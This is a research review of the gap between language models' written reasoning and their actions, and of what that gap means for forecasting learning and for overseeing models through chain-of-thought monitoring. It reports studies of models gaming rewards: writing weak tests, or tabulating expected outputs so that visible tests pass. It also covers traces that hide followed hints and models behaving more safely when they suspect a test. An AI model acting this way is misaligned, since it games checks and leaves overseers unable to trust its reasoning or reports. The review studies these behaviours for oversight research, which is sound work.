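In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in a trained model, an agent also called PaperGuide that answers questions about scientific papers. The agent first learned from a larger model's examples to draft a plan and then follow it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers and good drafts. The researchers tested the agent on a three-button bandit task and compared it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it was trained from. The third row of the table follows from the first two.

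| Share of decisions | PaperGuide-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning right | 16.5% | 13.7% |
| Reasoning and action both right | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Reasoning right, action wrong | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| Action right, among those with right reasoning | 50.3% | 41.6% |

When its reasoning was right, PaperGuide chose the right action more often than the other model did. But both models paired right reasoning with a wrong action in about 8% of all decisions, so PaperGuide's mismatch rate was lower only as a share of the decisions with right reasoning.

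Both models also identified the best of three buttons much less often than the 33% expected from random guessing, perhaps because many responses contained no usable calculation. The 50.3% and 41.6% therefore describe a small and possibly unusual set of decisions. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because PaperGuide had supervised fine-tuning as well and the comparison model had neither kind of extra training.

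### A gap that narrows within one response

A model's action can also move closer to what it appears to know as it writes a single response. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text, and it saw the whole grid before every move. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 games.

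To estimate the model's beliefs, the researchers trained probes to read its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open from its activations. Together, the probes gave a probability for each possible state of the game. To estimate values, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices. It looks for values that make the model's actual moves tend to lead to highly valued states. The belief-action gap is then

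gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

Both expected values use the probabilities from the probes. For example, suppose the probes give an 80% probability that the model is on one square and 20% that it is on the next. From the first square, moving up leads to a state worth 2 and moving left to one worth 1. From the second, moving up leads to a state worth 1 and moving left to one worth 3. The expected values are 1.8 for up and 1.4 for left, so if the model moves left, the gap is 0.4.

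The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model move without reasoning, and 0.268 when it reasoned first. But on states the probes hadn't seen in training, they identified the exact position less often after reasoning (13.1% of the time) than before it (34.8%). A clearer internal picture of the grid therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, although the model may have stored its position somewhere other than the last few tokens of the trace, which the probes read.

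The size of the drop is uncertain because the estimated values were poor, especially before reasoning. They correctly predicted 29.2% of the model's moves from new states before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Some of the initial gap may therefore reflect bad estimates of what the model valued rather than inconsistent behaviour. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so 0.467 and 0.268 may not be on quite the same scale.

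This gap also differs from the one in the bandit task, because the calculation doesn't use the content of the trace. Three decisions in which the model walked into a wall are closer to the bandit case. When the researchers asked separately whether the chosen direction was blocked, the model correctly answered that it was. These cases show that a model can report a fact and still act against it, but three selected examples can't show how common this is. The separate question may also have brought out information that the model didn't use when it chose its move.

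For 1,276 of the decisions, the researchers interrupted the trace at many points and made the model choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, at a median of 49% of the way through the trace. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify where the model committed to the final move in the text. The preference had nearly always settled before that point, by a median of 523 tokens. So even when the reasoning and the final action agree, the choice may be fixed well before it appears in the text.

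The model sometimes switched to a worse move while still answering questions about the grid correctly. At points in some traces, the researchers asked it six questions about the current state, such as whether there was a wall on its left. In 66 of the 161 cases where its preference changed from an optimal move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

However, the model's written reasoning still affected its choice of move. The researchers took unfinished traces and added a sentence claiming that the model's second-choice move was correct. This changed the model's choice every time if it had so far given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 95% or above. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of all cases.

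All of this happened within single responses by a fully trained model whose weights stayed the same, so the drop from 0.467 to 0.268 shows how reasoning affects a decision and doesn't show how training changes a model.

### Recited knowledge or readiness to learn?

The evidence from people gives little reason to treat right words with a wrong action as a sign of readiness to learn, because the ideas that predicted learning were mostly gestured but not spoken. Language models may also be better at explaining what to do than at doing it because they learn mostly from text. A model has probably read many explanations of UCB but far fewer records of someone following it for 50 presses. It could be like a child who has learned to say "both sides must be equal" but still writes 12 in the blank. That child may be about to understand equivalence, or may only be repeating what a teacher said.

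Gemma2 did slightly more than recite the UCB rule, because it had to apply it to a new history each time. Researchers could test how much it relied on recitation by giving it an unfamiliar rule of similar difficulty, such as one whose bonus depends on how long ago the player last pressed each button. If its traces became much less accurate, its success with UCB probably relied heavily on memorised text. If the traces stayed accurate but the actions were still wrong, recitation would be a poor explanation for the mismatch.

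To test whether the written scores affect the action at all, researchers could let the model finish its calculation, swap the scores of two buttons and check whether its choice follows the swap. They could also show the model its own scores in a new conversation and ask which is highest, as Rao and colleagues did with Claude's logic traces. A wrong answer would mean that the model has trouble reading the scores, not just acting on them.

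None of these tests would show that the model is ready to learn. To show that, we would have to compare models that act equally badly and find that those with more correct reasoning traces improve more after the same further training, including on bandit tasks with a different kind of reward.

Improvement after training would not be enough without that comparison, because models can learn to act well without writing any reasoning. When Schmied and colleagues trained models on the moves of a UCB player, regret fell to about UCB's level whether or not the examples included written calculations. But when they trained the 2B model by reinforcement learning without written reasoning, it only just matched an untrained copy that was allowed to reason. Writing seems to help a model learn from rewards, but this is not evidence that the 2B model's reasoning had to be right, because it was one of the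 models that struggled to calculate the scores.

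## Could the gap predict what a model will learn next?

No published study seems to have tested whether a model's mismatches at one checkpoint predict its gains at the next. Two studies come close, but their results suggest different answers. In many more studies, researchers have tried to predict learning from other signals, and a mismatch measure would have to add predictive power beyond those signals.

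### What a useful forecast needs

The gap G = A − F from the comparing and sorting experiments can peak too late to predict a gain before it happens.

The forecast should also specify which problems a model now fails but will soon solve, or which skills it will soon gain, because most models improve at something when they train. The model should then improve on the same ones when researchers repeat the training with other random seeds. Otherwise the forecast may only fit chance features of one run.

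Finally, the mismatches have to predict learning better than signals that are easier to measure, such as the success rate. A program or another model has to check the steps in every trace to find mismatches, but only the answers to calculate a success rate.

Even a fairly good signal can be wrong most of the time if the model is about to learn only a few of the problems it fails. Suppose a model fails 1,000 problems and is about to learn 100 of them. Mismatches occur on 60 of those 100 and on 180 of the other 900.

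| | About to be learned | Not about to be learned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| No mismatch | 40 | 720 | 760 |

The model then has a 25% chance (60 in 240) of soon learning a problem with a mismatch, compared with 5% for a problem without one. Predicting that it will soon learn every mismatched problem would still be wrong for three out of four of them.

The figures of 60% and 20% are invented, but they are close to those in the 1988 equation study, where 57% of the children who succeeded and 22% of those who did not were discordant. A discordant child still had a 62% chance of success, because 38% of all the children succeeded. The same signal would be much less reliable for a model working on problems it rarely learns.

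### How often the model already succeeds

An obvious rival is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. Reinforcement-learning methods already use this to choose problems, because of how they calculate the training signal. GRPO, for example, samples several responses to a problem and scores each one relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

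If a model's responses to a problem are all correct or all incorrect, there is no difference between them to learn from. Many training methods therefore favour problems that the model solves only some of the time.

*DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. In one version, the model wrote five responses to each problem, and training used the problem only if two or three of them were right. Ordinary GRPO raised the average score of a 7-billion-weight model from 42.0% to 49.8%, and adding the filter gave 49.9%. None of the eight methods for selecting or reweighting responses clearly improved on ordinary training over 12 seeds. The selection method that led after three seeds scored below ordinary training after 12, so a study of mismatches with only a few seeds could easily give a misleading result.

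That experiment measured how much the whole model improved. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, measured improvement on individual problems, using 18 further-trained versions of two small models. The main analysis covered competition maths problems that the original model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of its attempts. A problem's starting success rate correlated only weakly with its later gain (0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other).

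Low correlations could mean that the gains were mostly random. To check, Duan measured how well separate training runs agreed on which problems improved. From this agreement, the best correlation that any predictor could be expected to reach was about 0.9. The share of the predictable variation that a signal captures is then

(correlation of the signal / highest possible correlation)²

The strongest signal was how often a larger model from the same family solved the problem. For the first model, its correlation with the gains was 0.52 and the maximum possible was 0.95, so it accounted for about 30% of the predictable variation. For the second model, it accounted for 24%. Combining it with the other signals did not improve the predictions.

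So there is room for a better signal, which would probably have to measure how a particular model handles a problem. Improvement on individual problems correlated only weakly (0.25) between the two original models, and for the model that Duan checked, labels for the topic, the number of steps and similar features explained almost nothing about which problems improved. A mismatch measures how a model handles a problem, but Duan did not test it as a signal.

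The best predictor of how much a model would improve on a problem was how much it had improved in another training run. The gains from one existing checkpoint correlated with those of a new run at 0.52 and 0.34 for the two models, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for the best signal from the original model. Part of this correlation was an artefact, because both gains used the same estimate of the starting success rate. If that estimate is too low by chance, the problem seems to improve in both runs. With separate estimates, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, still higher than the 0.28 and 0.16 for the original model's best signal.

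A model's final success rate on a problem is much easier to predict than its improvement. For one of the models, the starting success rate on a problem had a correlation of 0.57 with the final success rate but only 0.14 with the gain. Brainerd criticised the early studies of children for confusing final performance with improvement.

Forecasts for whole models have this problem too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that pretraining checkpoints with higher success rates before reinforcement learning generally had higher rates after it. But *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that fine-tuning on short, simple examples could raise a model's score quickly and leave it with much less to gain from later reinforcement learning.

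A short trial run can reveal differences between problems that their starting success rates don't show. In *Beyond Solvability*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 3% of a set of problems, then measured how much its success rate had changed on the whole set. They split problems with the same starting success rate into two halves, according to how much the model had improved on them. For the hardest maths problems, both halves started at about 0.15%. A new model trained on the half with more improvement reached a peak accuracy of 43% on standard maths tests, compared with 34% for a model trained on the other half.

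Averaged over the whole of training, the difference was much smaller (35.5% against 33.8%), and each result comes from only two seeds. The comparison also measures how useful the problems were for training, which may differ from how much the model improved on them. Still, the result suggests that problems with equal success rates can differ in a way that matters for learning, and a study of mismatches would have nothing to detect without differences of that kind.

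### Right answers with wrong steps

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the more encouraging of the two results that bear directly on mismatches. They used Qwen3-32B to check the reasoning traces behind correct answers from three other models, and it found flawed steps in 20% to 40% of them. The flaws were most common on problems that a model rarely solved. Ding and colleagues call these flawed but correct responses "stepping stones", because a model may reach correct answers this way before it can produce a sound solution.

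However, they inferred the stage of learning from the success rate and did not follow individual problems over time, so the pattern could arise without any learning. Suppose flawed steps lead to a right answer in 5% of attempts at every problem. If sound reasoning succeeds in another 5% of attempts at a hard problem, half of the right answers to that problem have flawed steps. If it succeeds in 75% of attempts at an easy problem, only about 6% do.

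When Ding and colleagues followed one model through reinforcement learning, the share of right answers with flawed steps stayed near 30% while accuracy rose. When they treated those responses as wrong during training, accuracy rose more slowly at first but ended higher. The trial was preliminary, but its result fits the idea that such responses help learning early on and hinder it later.

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found that flawed reasoning steps were associated with less learning. They studied problems that a model solved less than 10% of the time at the start of training. By the end, the model had not meaningfully improved on roughly half of the problems it had solved at least once during training. Its correct answers to the problems without meaningful improvement often followed incoherent or wrong steps.

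The difference between the two groups remained even when Chen and colleagues arranged the training to include more right answers, with one right response for every seven wrong ones on each problem. They also compared how each problem's right responses would change the model's weights. For the problems that did not improve, these changes had little in common with the changes from other problems. This makes sense if many of the right answers were lucky, since a lucky answer, like an irrelevant gesture in the chemistry study, contains nothing that would help with other problems.

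This evidence is retrospective, because Chen and colleagues sorted the problems by outcome before looking at the reasoning. The sorting is also less reliable than it seems. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and found that the "unlearnable" problems did improve, at about a third of the rate of the learnable ones. Changing only the rule for combining five training runs raised the number of problems classed as "unlearnable" from 74 to 228.

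### Answers a probe can read early

A model's activations may contain information about an answer before the model can give it. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) looked for this in a model with 30 million weights. The model answered questions about an invented world by following chains of relations between entities, with 40 possible answers. Once it got more than 95% of new questions right, training moved on to longer chains.

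Accuracy alone was a very poor guide to what this model would learn next. In a version with English-like questions, it took 13,055 epochs to learn chains of three relations, then only 8 more to learn chains of four. During the first stage, it never correctly answered more than 3 of 40 test questions about chains of four, and at the end of that stage it answered none correctly.

Lam-Muir trained probes to predict the right answer from the model's activations just before it responded, using only questions the model had not yet answered correctly. When the questions were strings of symbols, the probe was right 10.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the model and 2.5% for random guessing. For the English-like questions, the probe was right 5.6% of the time, barely more than the 4.8% from a baseline that used only the frequency of each answer.

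So some information about the answer was present before the model could give it, at least in the symbolic version. But the signal was weak, and the model may not have used the information. Lam-Muir also did not compare questions the model was about to learn with ones it would learn much later, which a forecast would require.

The next step was to run the probe at successive checkpoints and see whether the signal grew as the model got closer to learning the answer. This couldn't be done properly because a question qualified only until the model got it right. The set of questions therefore kept changing, and some dropped out because the model had learned them.

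This can mislead. Suppose a probe is right 18% of the time on 50 questions and 2% of the time on another 50, for an average of 10%. The model then learns 40 questions from the first group, and they drop out of the average. The average over the remaining 60 falls to about 5%, although the probe works as well as before on each of them.

Following a fixed set of questions would avoid this, but too few qualified for long enough. Even for two neighbouring checkpoints, the largest fixed set had 84 questions and did not cover all 40 answers. No question qualified throughout the stage, so Lam-Muir did not run the analysis. A study that measured mismatches only on problems the model still fails would face the same difficulty. The studies of children avoided it by choosing the children before the lesson and retesting them all afterwards.

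A probe should also be compared with simply reading the trace. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that a model's activations could be used to predict, before it stated its answer, whether the answer would be right. But a second model, trained to judge the visible text, predicted this about as well. That result concerns single responses, not training, but the same comparison would be worth making at successive checkpoints.

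### Do traces get longer before a model improves?

The length of a trace is even easier to measure than the success rate, because it doesn't require checking the answer. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) trained several models by reinforcement learning on programming, school maths and common-sense questions. At first, the traces grew longer while accuracy stayed low. Accuracy then began to rise, and the traces stopped growing at around the time it peaked. Later, the traces became shorter while accuracy stayed about level.

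Singh and colleagues compare this to the "four stages of competence", a popular account of how people go from not noticing their mistakes to using a skill without conscious effort, but they describe their use of the stages as "interpretive rather than diagnostic". If the pattern held for individual tasks, longer traces could give early warning of a gain. But the published curve pools different models and tasks, and the researchers did not use length to forecast anything. They report training for 100 iterations and measuring every 50, which would leave very few points from each run.

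The gap widened here too, as right answers became more common and right traces became less common. However, a trace had to include every step to count as right, so a model that had learned to skip obvious steps would fail without writing anything false. Part of the gap may therefore just reflect shorter traces.

### Forecasting reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) showed that researchers can forecast when reward hacking will become widespread during training without using the model's stated reasoning. In the main experiment, models worked on programming problems and could earn the full reward for wrong code by writing a weak test that the code would pass. The paper defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the responses were hacks.

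The forecast comes from a simulator, also called SimHack, that needs two inputs. One is a large sample of responses from before training, labelled "correct", "hack" or "other", which gives the starting probability of each behaviour on each problem. The other is a set of complete training runs, here ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights. SimHack uses these runs to estimate how a reward for a behaviour on one problem changes the probabilities on all the others. It can then simulate a new training plan step by step, drawing responses from the current probabilities and updating those probabilities at each step.

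Deng and colleagues tested this on a model with 4 billion weights, using eight training plans and ten real runs of each.

| Forecast based on | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation with the real onsets |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same plan | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Both methods had zero error for one plan, probably because hacking never took over in those runs. In such cases, the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. Without that plan, SimHack's average error would be about 13%, still roughly half that of the real runs.

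The starting rate of hacking was not enough by itself to predict the onset. A model that hacked more often at first could take longer to reach it, and the order of the training problems also mattered. In real training, four new orderings chosen with the simulator delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orderings.

The models ran with written reasoning switched off, so the forecasts could not have depended on mismatches. Sampled behaviour and earlier runs were enough to make the forecasts. But hacking may be easier to forecast than a new ability, because it often appears in samples taken before training. SimHack also needs earlier runs on the same problems, much as Duan's best predictor needed an existing checkpoint. A mismatch measure would be most useful when no such runs exist.

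### The children's experiment, with a model

Researchers could adapt the experiment with children fairly directly. They would start with one checkpoint and a large set of problems that it usually fails. The problems should have steps that a program can check, and common wrong methods should lead to different wrong answers, as in the equivalence problems. The researchers would then sort the problems by what the failed responses usually look like.

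| Failed responses on this problem | Closest case in the studies of children |
|---|---|
| Right steps, wrong answer | A correct procedure that appears in only one channel |
| Wrong steps, and a wrong answer that does not follow from them | Two different wrong procedures |
| Wrong steps, and a wrong answer that follows from them | One wrong procedure in both speech and gesture |

Responses with no final answer need a separate category. Duan found that one model improved more on problems where it had often failed to finish with an answer in the required format, because training corrected that failure. Counting such responses as right steps with a wrong answer could make mismatches seem more predictive than they are. The researchers should also record how often the model's occasional right answers follow wrong steps, since Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the model may improve less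 on those problems.

Next, the researchers would match problems of different types that have the same success rate. This takes many samples. Chakma and colleagues found that two lists of hard problems, each based on 8 to 16 responses per problem, overlapped by only 63% to 73%, and estimated that a 90% overlap would take 242 responses. If the true success rate is 5%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 10 responses and 1.4 with 240. The researchers should then use a fresh sample to measure the starting score for the gain, so that problems chosen after an unlucky first sample don't seem to improve when the model has learned nothing.

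The researchers would then train several copies of the checkpoint for the same number of steps, each with a different seed. Training should use different problems of the same kind as the test problems. Under RLVR, a problem provides a signal only when some responses are right, so including the test problems would favour those the model already solves occasionally. It would also make sense to train some copies on worked examples and others by RLVR, since children's mismatches sometimes predicted learning after one kind of lesson but not another.

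*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that hard problems improve late and need many more training steps than easy ones, so a short experiment could miss most of the gains. The researchers should therefore measure gains over both a short and a long period, chosen in advance. They should also count the problems that go from solved to unsolved. *RLoop* (2025) reports that this often happens to more than 10% of problems between two checkpoints, and that the figure can reach 35%.

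There would be good evidence that the gap predicts learning if models later improved more on problems where their steps were right but their answers wrong than on problems with the same success rate where their wrong answers matched their stated steps, and if this held across most seeds. The type of mismatch would also have to improve a forecast that already used the success rate, the length of the trace and a larger model's success rate. If contradictions between two wrong ideas predicted gains just as well, general instability would explain the gains better than a useful idea in the trace.

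If matched problems with and without mismatches gained about equally, and the uncertainty was small enough to rule out a useful difference, that would be evidence against the gap predicting learning for that model and kind of training. If problems with mismatches gained more before matching but not after, mismatches would only be a laborious way to measure the success rate. If problems with mismatches consistently gained less, the gap would instead predict which problems the model is unlikely to learn soon.

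## Could the gap help people oversee a model?

The gap may help people oversee a model even if it can't forecast what the model will learn. When a model's answers start to depart from its stated reasoning, something has changed, and overseers need to find out what. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Stated reasoning is an important part of that evidence.

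OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows why a change can be hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card, its safety report on the model, that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models, according to an extract in *astra is hard to monitor*. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that Astra also writes out its reasoning less often, which OpenAI says it did not intend. Astra may need fewer written steps, or it may have learned to leave things out.

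### Four reasons for a changed gap

| What may have changed | A check that would help to identify it |
|---|---|
| The model has a new ability and can do more without writing | Ask for answers to new problems without written steps |
| The model has learned a shortcut | Include problems on which the shortcut gives a wrong answer |
| The model writes in a different format | Have checkpoints continue each other's traces, and count missing traces separately |
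| The model has learned to leave reasons out | Compare how often a hint changes the answer with how often the trace mentions it |

A new ability could explain the gap. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that pretrained models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, are better at reasoning without written steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also compiles evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and this ability. This explanation is not entirely reassuring, because people can't read reasoning that a model no longer writes.

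Accuracy without written steps can also rise because of a shortcut, as it did on the ProsQA puzzles, which contained unintended clues. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, trained models to repair faulty programs and rewarded them for passing tests that were visible in the prompt. The models soon passed nearly all of these tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. They often wrote a table of the expected output for each visible test instead of fixing the program.

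To design a check like this, an overseer needs some idea of what the shortcut might be. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a method that could help identify it. The researchers save a model's responses and rewards throughout training, pick the five questions whose rewards varied most, and have a language model describe what the reward seems to favour.

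A change of format is easier to rule out. The swap Dalton used on Olmo 3's addition traces could show whether a wider gap comes from how a checkpoint writes its steps or from how it uses them.

The last explanation is that the same things still influence the model, but it no longer mentions them. Jia and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-weight model on maths problems without hints, one by ordinary reinforcement learning and one by a modified method. They tested both copies on 1,000 new problems with wrong hints added. Both copies followed the hints about equally often throughout training. But as training went on, the ordinary copy's trace became less likely to mention a hint it had followed. This did not happen with the modified copy.

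A model can also change in more than one of these ways at once, so finding one explanation doesn't rule out the others.

### Monitorability during training

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) defined monitorability as how well an overseer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. In its 2026 study, OpenAI measured how well models can reason without written steps and control what appears in the trace, two abilities that should make monitoring harder. Some changes to a model's architecture improved reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

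The finding about control differs from the one eight months earlier, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over their traces and that more post-training reduced it further. So a reassuring result for one generation of models may not hold for the next. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested leading models before release and found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

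Reinforcement learning can also make traces more informative, as it did early in Anthropic's experiment. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that this effect depends heavily on the training data, especially its diversity and whether it includes practice in following instructions. Models that reasoned better did not necessarily have more transparent traces. Traces became more informative mainly because responses varied less and the models attended more to the prompt, not because answers depended more on the trace. A narrower gap is therefore not good evidence that a model has started to use its written steps.

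*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* examined every stage of training for traces in which the model wrote that it might be undergoing a test. The researchers gave each checkpoint the same 444 safety prompts, most of them harmful requests, and sampled eight responses to each. A second model judged the traces.

| Stage | How often traces mentioned a possible test |
|---|---|
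| Pretraining | About 1.2% of traces at the end |
| SFT | Much more often, with a slight decline during the stage |
| DPO | Sharply less often |
| RLVR | Rising again, to about 1.5 times the rate at the start of the stage |

During pretraining, the share of responses with a correctly formatted trace rose from 0% to 68%. The model was therefore learning to write traces long before it often mentioned tests in them.

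Much of the later pattern probably comes from the training data. The researchers compared responses to 6,735 prompts that appeared in both the SFT and the DPO data. A possible test was mentioned in 21% of the SFT examples, 8% of the preferred DPO responses and 1.6% of the rejected ones. The model probably learned to make these statements by imitating the SFT examples. The DPO result is more puzzling, because the model made fewer such statements after DPO even though they were more common in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. The researchers suggest that the model was still learning from the many preferred responses that didn't contain them.

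The model may just have stopped writing about tests after DPO, but an overseer who saw only the drop in mentions might conclude that it had become worse at recognising them. On questions where the model mentioned a test in some responses but not others, the researchers compared how often it refused with and without the mention. The difference seemed to grow during RLVR, but it varied a lot between checkpoints. In an earlier study, several models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often when they mentioned a test, which makes a model look safer than it is.

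A change in one model also may not appear in another. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested checkpoints of two models that other researchers had trained to exploit flawed rewards. In a coding task, nudges in the prompt could make a model switch to a different software library, and a monitor checked for this influence.

| Model | Runs with a switch, first to last | Monitor's detection rate |
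|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 41% to 22% | Fell from 75% to 25% |
| GPT-OSS | 77% to 59% | Stayed between 88% and 94% |

If the detection rate is the share of switches that the monitor caught, undetected switches rose from about 10% of all runs to about 17%. Someone looking only at the switch rate could miss this and think that OLMo was improving. The researchers present these results only as an illustration, because they had few checkpoints and small samples.

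### When faithfulness becomes the target

If the gap is a problem, developers could try to train it away. Jia and colleagues set out three requirements for a faithful trace, where P is the prompt, C the trace and A the answer:

- H(A | C) is low, so someone who reads the trace can predict the answer.
- I(P; A | C) is close to zero, so the prompt adds almost nothing to that prediction.
- Changing C changes A, so the model really uses the trace.

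H measures uncertainty, and I measures how much information the prompt adds about the answer once the trace is known. If a hint in the prompt changes the answer without appearing in the trace, the prompt adds information, so the trace is incomplete.

Their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, leaves the reward unchanged but lets only the reasoning tokens directly change the model's weights. They tested it on arithmetic problems with a note giving a Stanford professor's guess at the answer. The guess was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a model with a billion weights learned to follow the professor and reached about 75% accuracy, but seldom mentioned the guess in its reasoning. With CoT Gradient, it mentioned the guess much more often and solved more of the problems the professor got wrong.

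The score for mentions is generous because it counts any trace that contains the guessed number, and when the guess is right, a trace that works out the answer properly will usually contain that number too. Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers changed the guess in either the prompt or the trace and measured which change affected the answer more. The prompt became increasingly important with ordinary training, while with CoT Gradient the trace mattered at least about as much as the prompt.

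In the program-repair task, CoT Gradient made the shortcut more visible in the reasoning but didn't remove it. Its traces often contained the table of expected outputs, which almost never appeared in traces from ordinary training. In a published example, though, the trace describes the table as a corrected version of the program, so it shows the shortcut without identifying it as one. Anyone who read the final program would also have seen the table. Visible reasoning would help more where the final answer doesn't reveal the shortcut.

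Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, put a measure of faithfulness into the reward itself. Their model, Qwen3-8B, read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. The reward was

reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

"Correct" is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. "Dependence" is 1 if the model decides differently when the researchers cut its trace short, and 0 otherwise. A right decision therefore earns 1.3 if it seems to depend on the full trace, and 1 if it does not.

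Without any reasoning, this model spoke up at almost every opportunity, so cutting or replacing the trace could push it towards speaking, regardless of what the missing text contained. Before any of this training, cutting the trace in half changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The difference, 12.6 percentage points, is a better estimate of how much the content of the first half mattered.

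Mendi and Bent trained three copies with each reward and measured the same difference afterwards.

| Reward | First copy | Second copy | Third copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 4.6 points | −7.0 points | 11.0 points |
| Correct decisions plus the dependence bonus | 8.0 points | 11.0 points | 6.3 points |

All six copies scored below the 12.6 points the model scored before training. The bonus may have prevented some of the decline, but three copies are too few to tell when results vary this much. Decision quality hardly changed. Mendi and Bent point out that a model could earn the bonus by depending on the presence of reasoning text rather than its content. They did not show that their model had learned to do this, but the reward does not distinguish between the two kinds of dependence. They relate the problem to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable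 once people optimise for it.

Developers who use a measure as a reward therefore need a separate measure to check it. In *Drop the Act*, for example, Parekh and Goyal (2026) tried to reduce the text that a model writes after it could already give the right answer. During training, they used a probe to detect such text and gave no reward to responses with too much of it. They then evaluated the results on programming problems with the same probe and with a GPT-4.1 judge that had no access to the probe's scores.

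| Share of responses with a problem | Ordinary training | Training with the probe |
|---|---|---|
| According to the probe | 26.7% | 7.6% |
| According to the separate judge | 51% | 27% |

Both measures showed an improvement, but anyone who relied on the probe alone would have overestimated it. The probe showed a 72% reduction and the judge only 47%. When another judge compared pairs of responses, it found more padding in the one from ordinary training 57% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The final model also solved slightly fewer problems (18.3% against 21.4%), although its best score during training had been higher.

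Other studies have also used this separation. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) used one judge for the reward and three different monitors for the evaluation. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) left monitors out of the reward and instead rewarded traces that were informative about the model's own output. This improved monitoring for three models whose traces had become less informative. However, a trace can be informative about an answer without having determined it. The paper also leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or carry over to other monitors.

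### Who can measure the gap?

Outside researchers often can't compare the trace with the answer, because several current models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, show users only a summary of their reasoning. In those cases, researchers can measure only the gap between the summary and the behaviour, and that gap also depends on how the developer produces the summary.

Suppose a model follows a hint in 1,000 responses and mentions it in 600 of the traces. If the summaries keep three quarters of those mentions, an outsider finds 450. If the developer later shortens the summaries and they keep only half, the outsider finds 300 and may report that the model has become less open, even though its traces haven't changed. A summary could also remove a contradiction that was clear in the trace.

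Following the gap through training also requires checkpoints, and for most leading models only the developer has them. Olmo 3 is an exception. Other developers could run an agreed set of tests on their own checkpoints and publish the results, counting missing traces, hints followed and hints mentioned separately. There is some precedent. OpenAI has published how its base models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning, and draganover wants all leading developers to do the same.

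### When to look more closely

The gap is probably most useful as a prompt for further tests. Developers already have the traces, so tracking mismatches on a fixed set of questions would take fairly little work. If a model's usual mismatch rate is 5% on 1,000 questions, the rate would normally vary by chance between about 3.6% and 6.4%. A checkpoint at 9% would then justify running the four checks in the first table, even if the cause turned out to be a change of format. A sudden fall would justify them too, especially if the developer had recently started to reward consistency.

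In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring traces alongside other safety methods, because monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and may stop working as training methods change. The gap has the same weaknesses. It also doesn't measure how serious a mismatch is, so a wrong intermediate number in a maths problem counts as much as a hidden reason for deleting a file.

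A small gap is much weaker evidence than a large one. A consistency test would miss the altered calculations that Olmo 3 sometimes wrote to reach a planted answer. The test questions may also not give the model any reason to behave badly. Even with suitable questions and a perfect measure, a model that showed no mismatches in 300 responses could have a true mismatch rate of about 1%, or 10,000 mismatches in a million similar responses.
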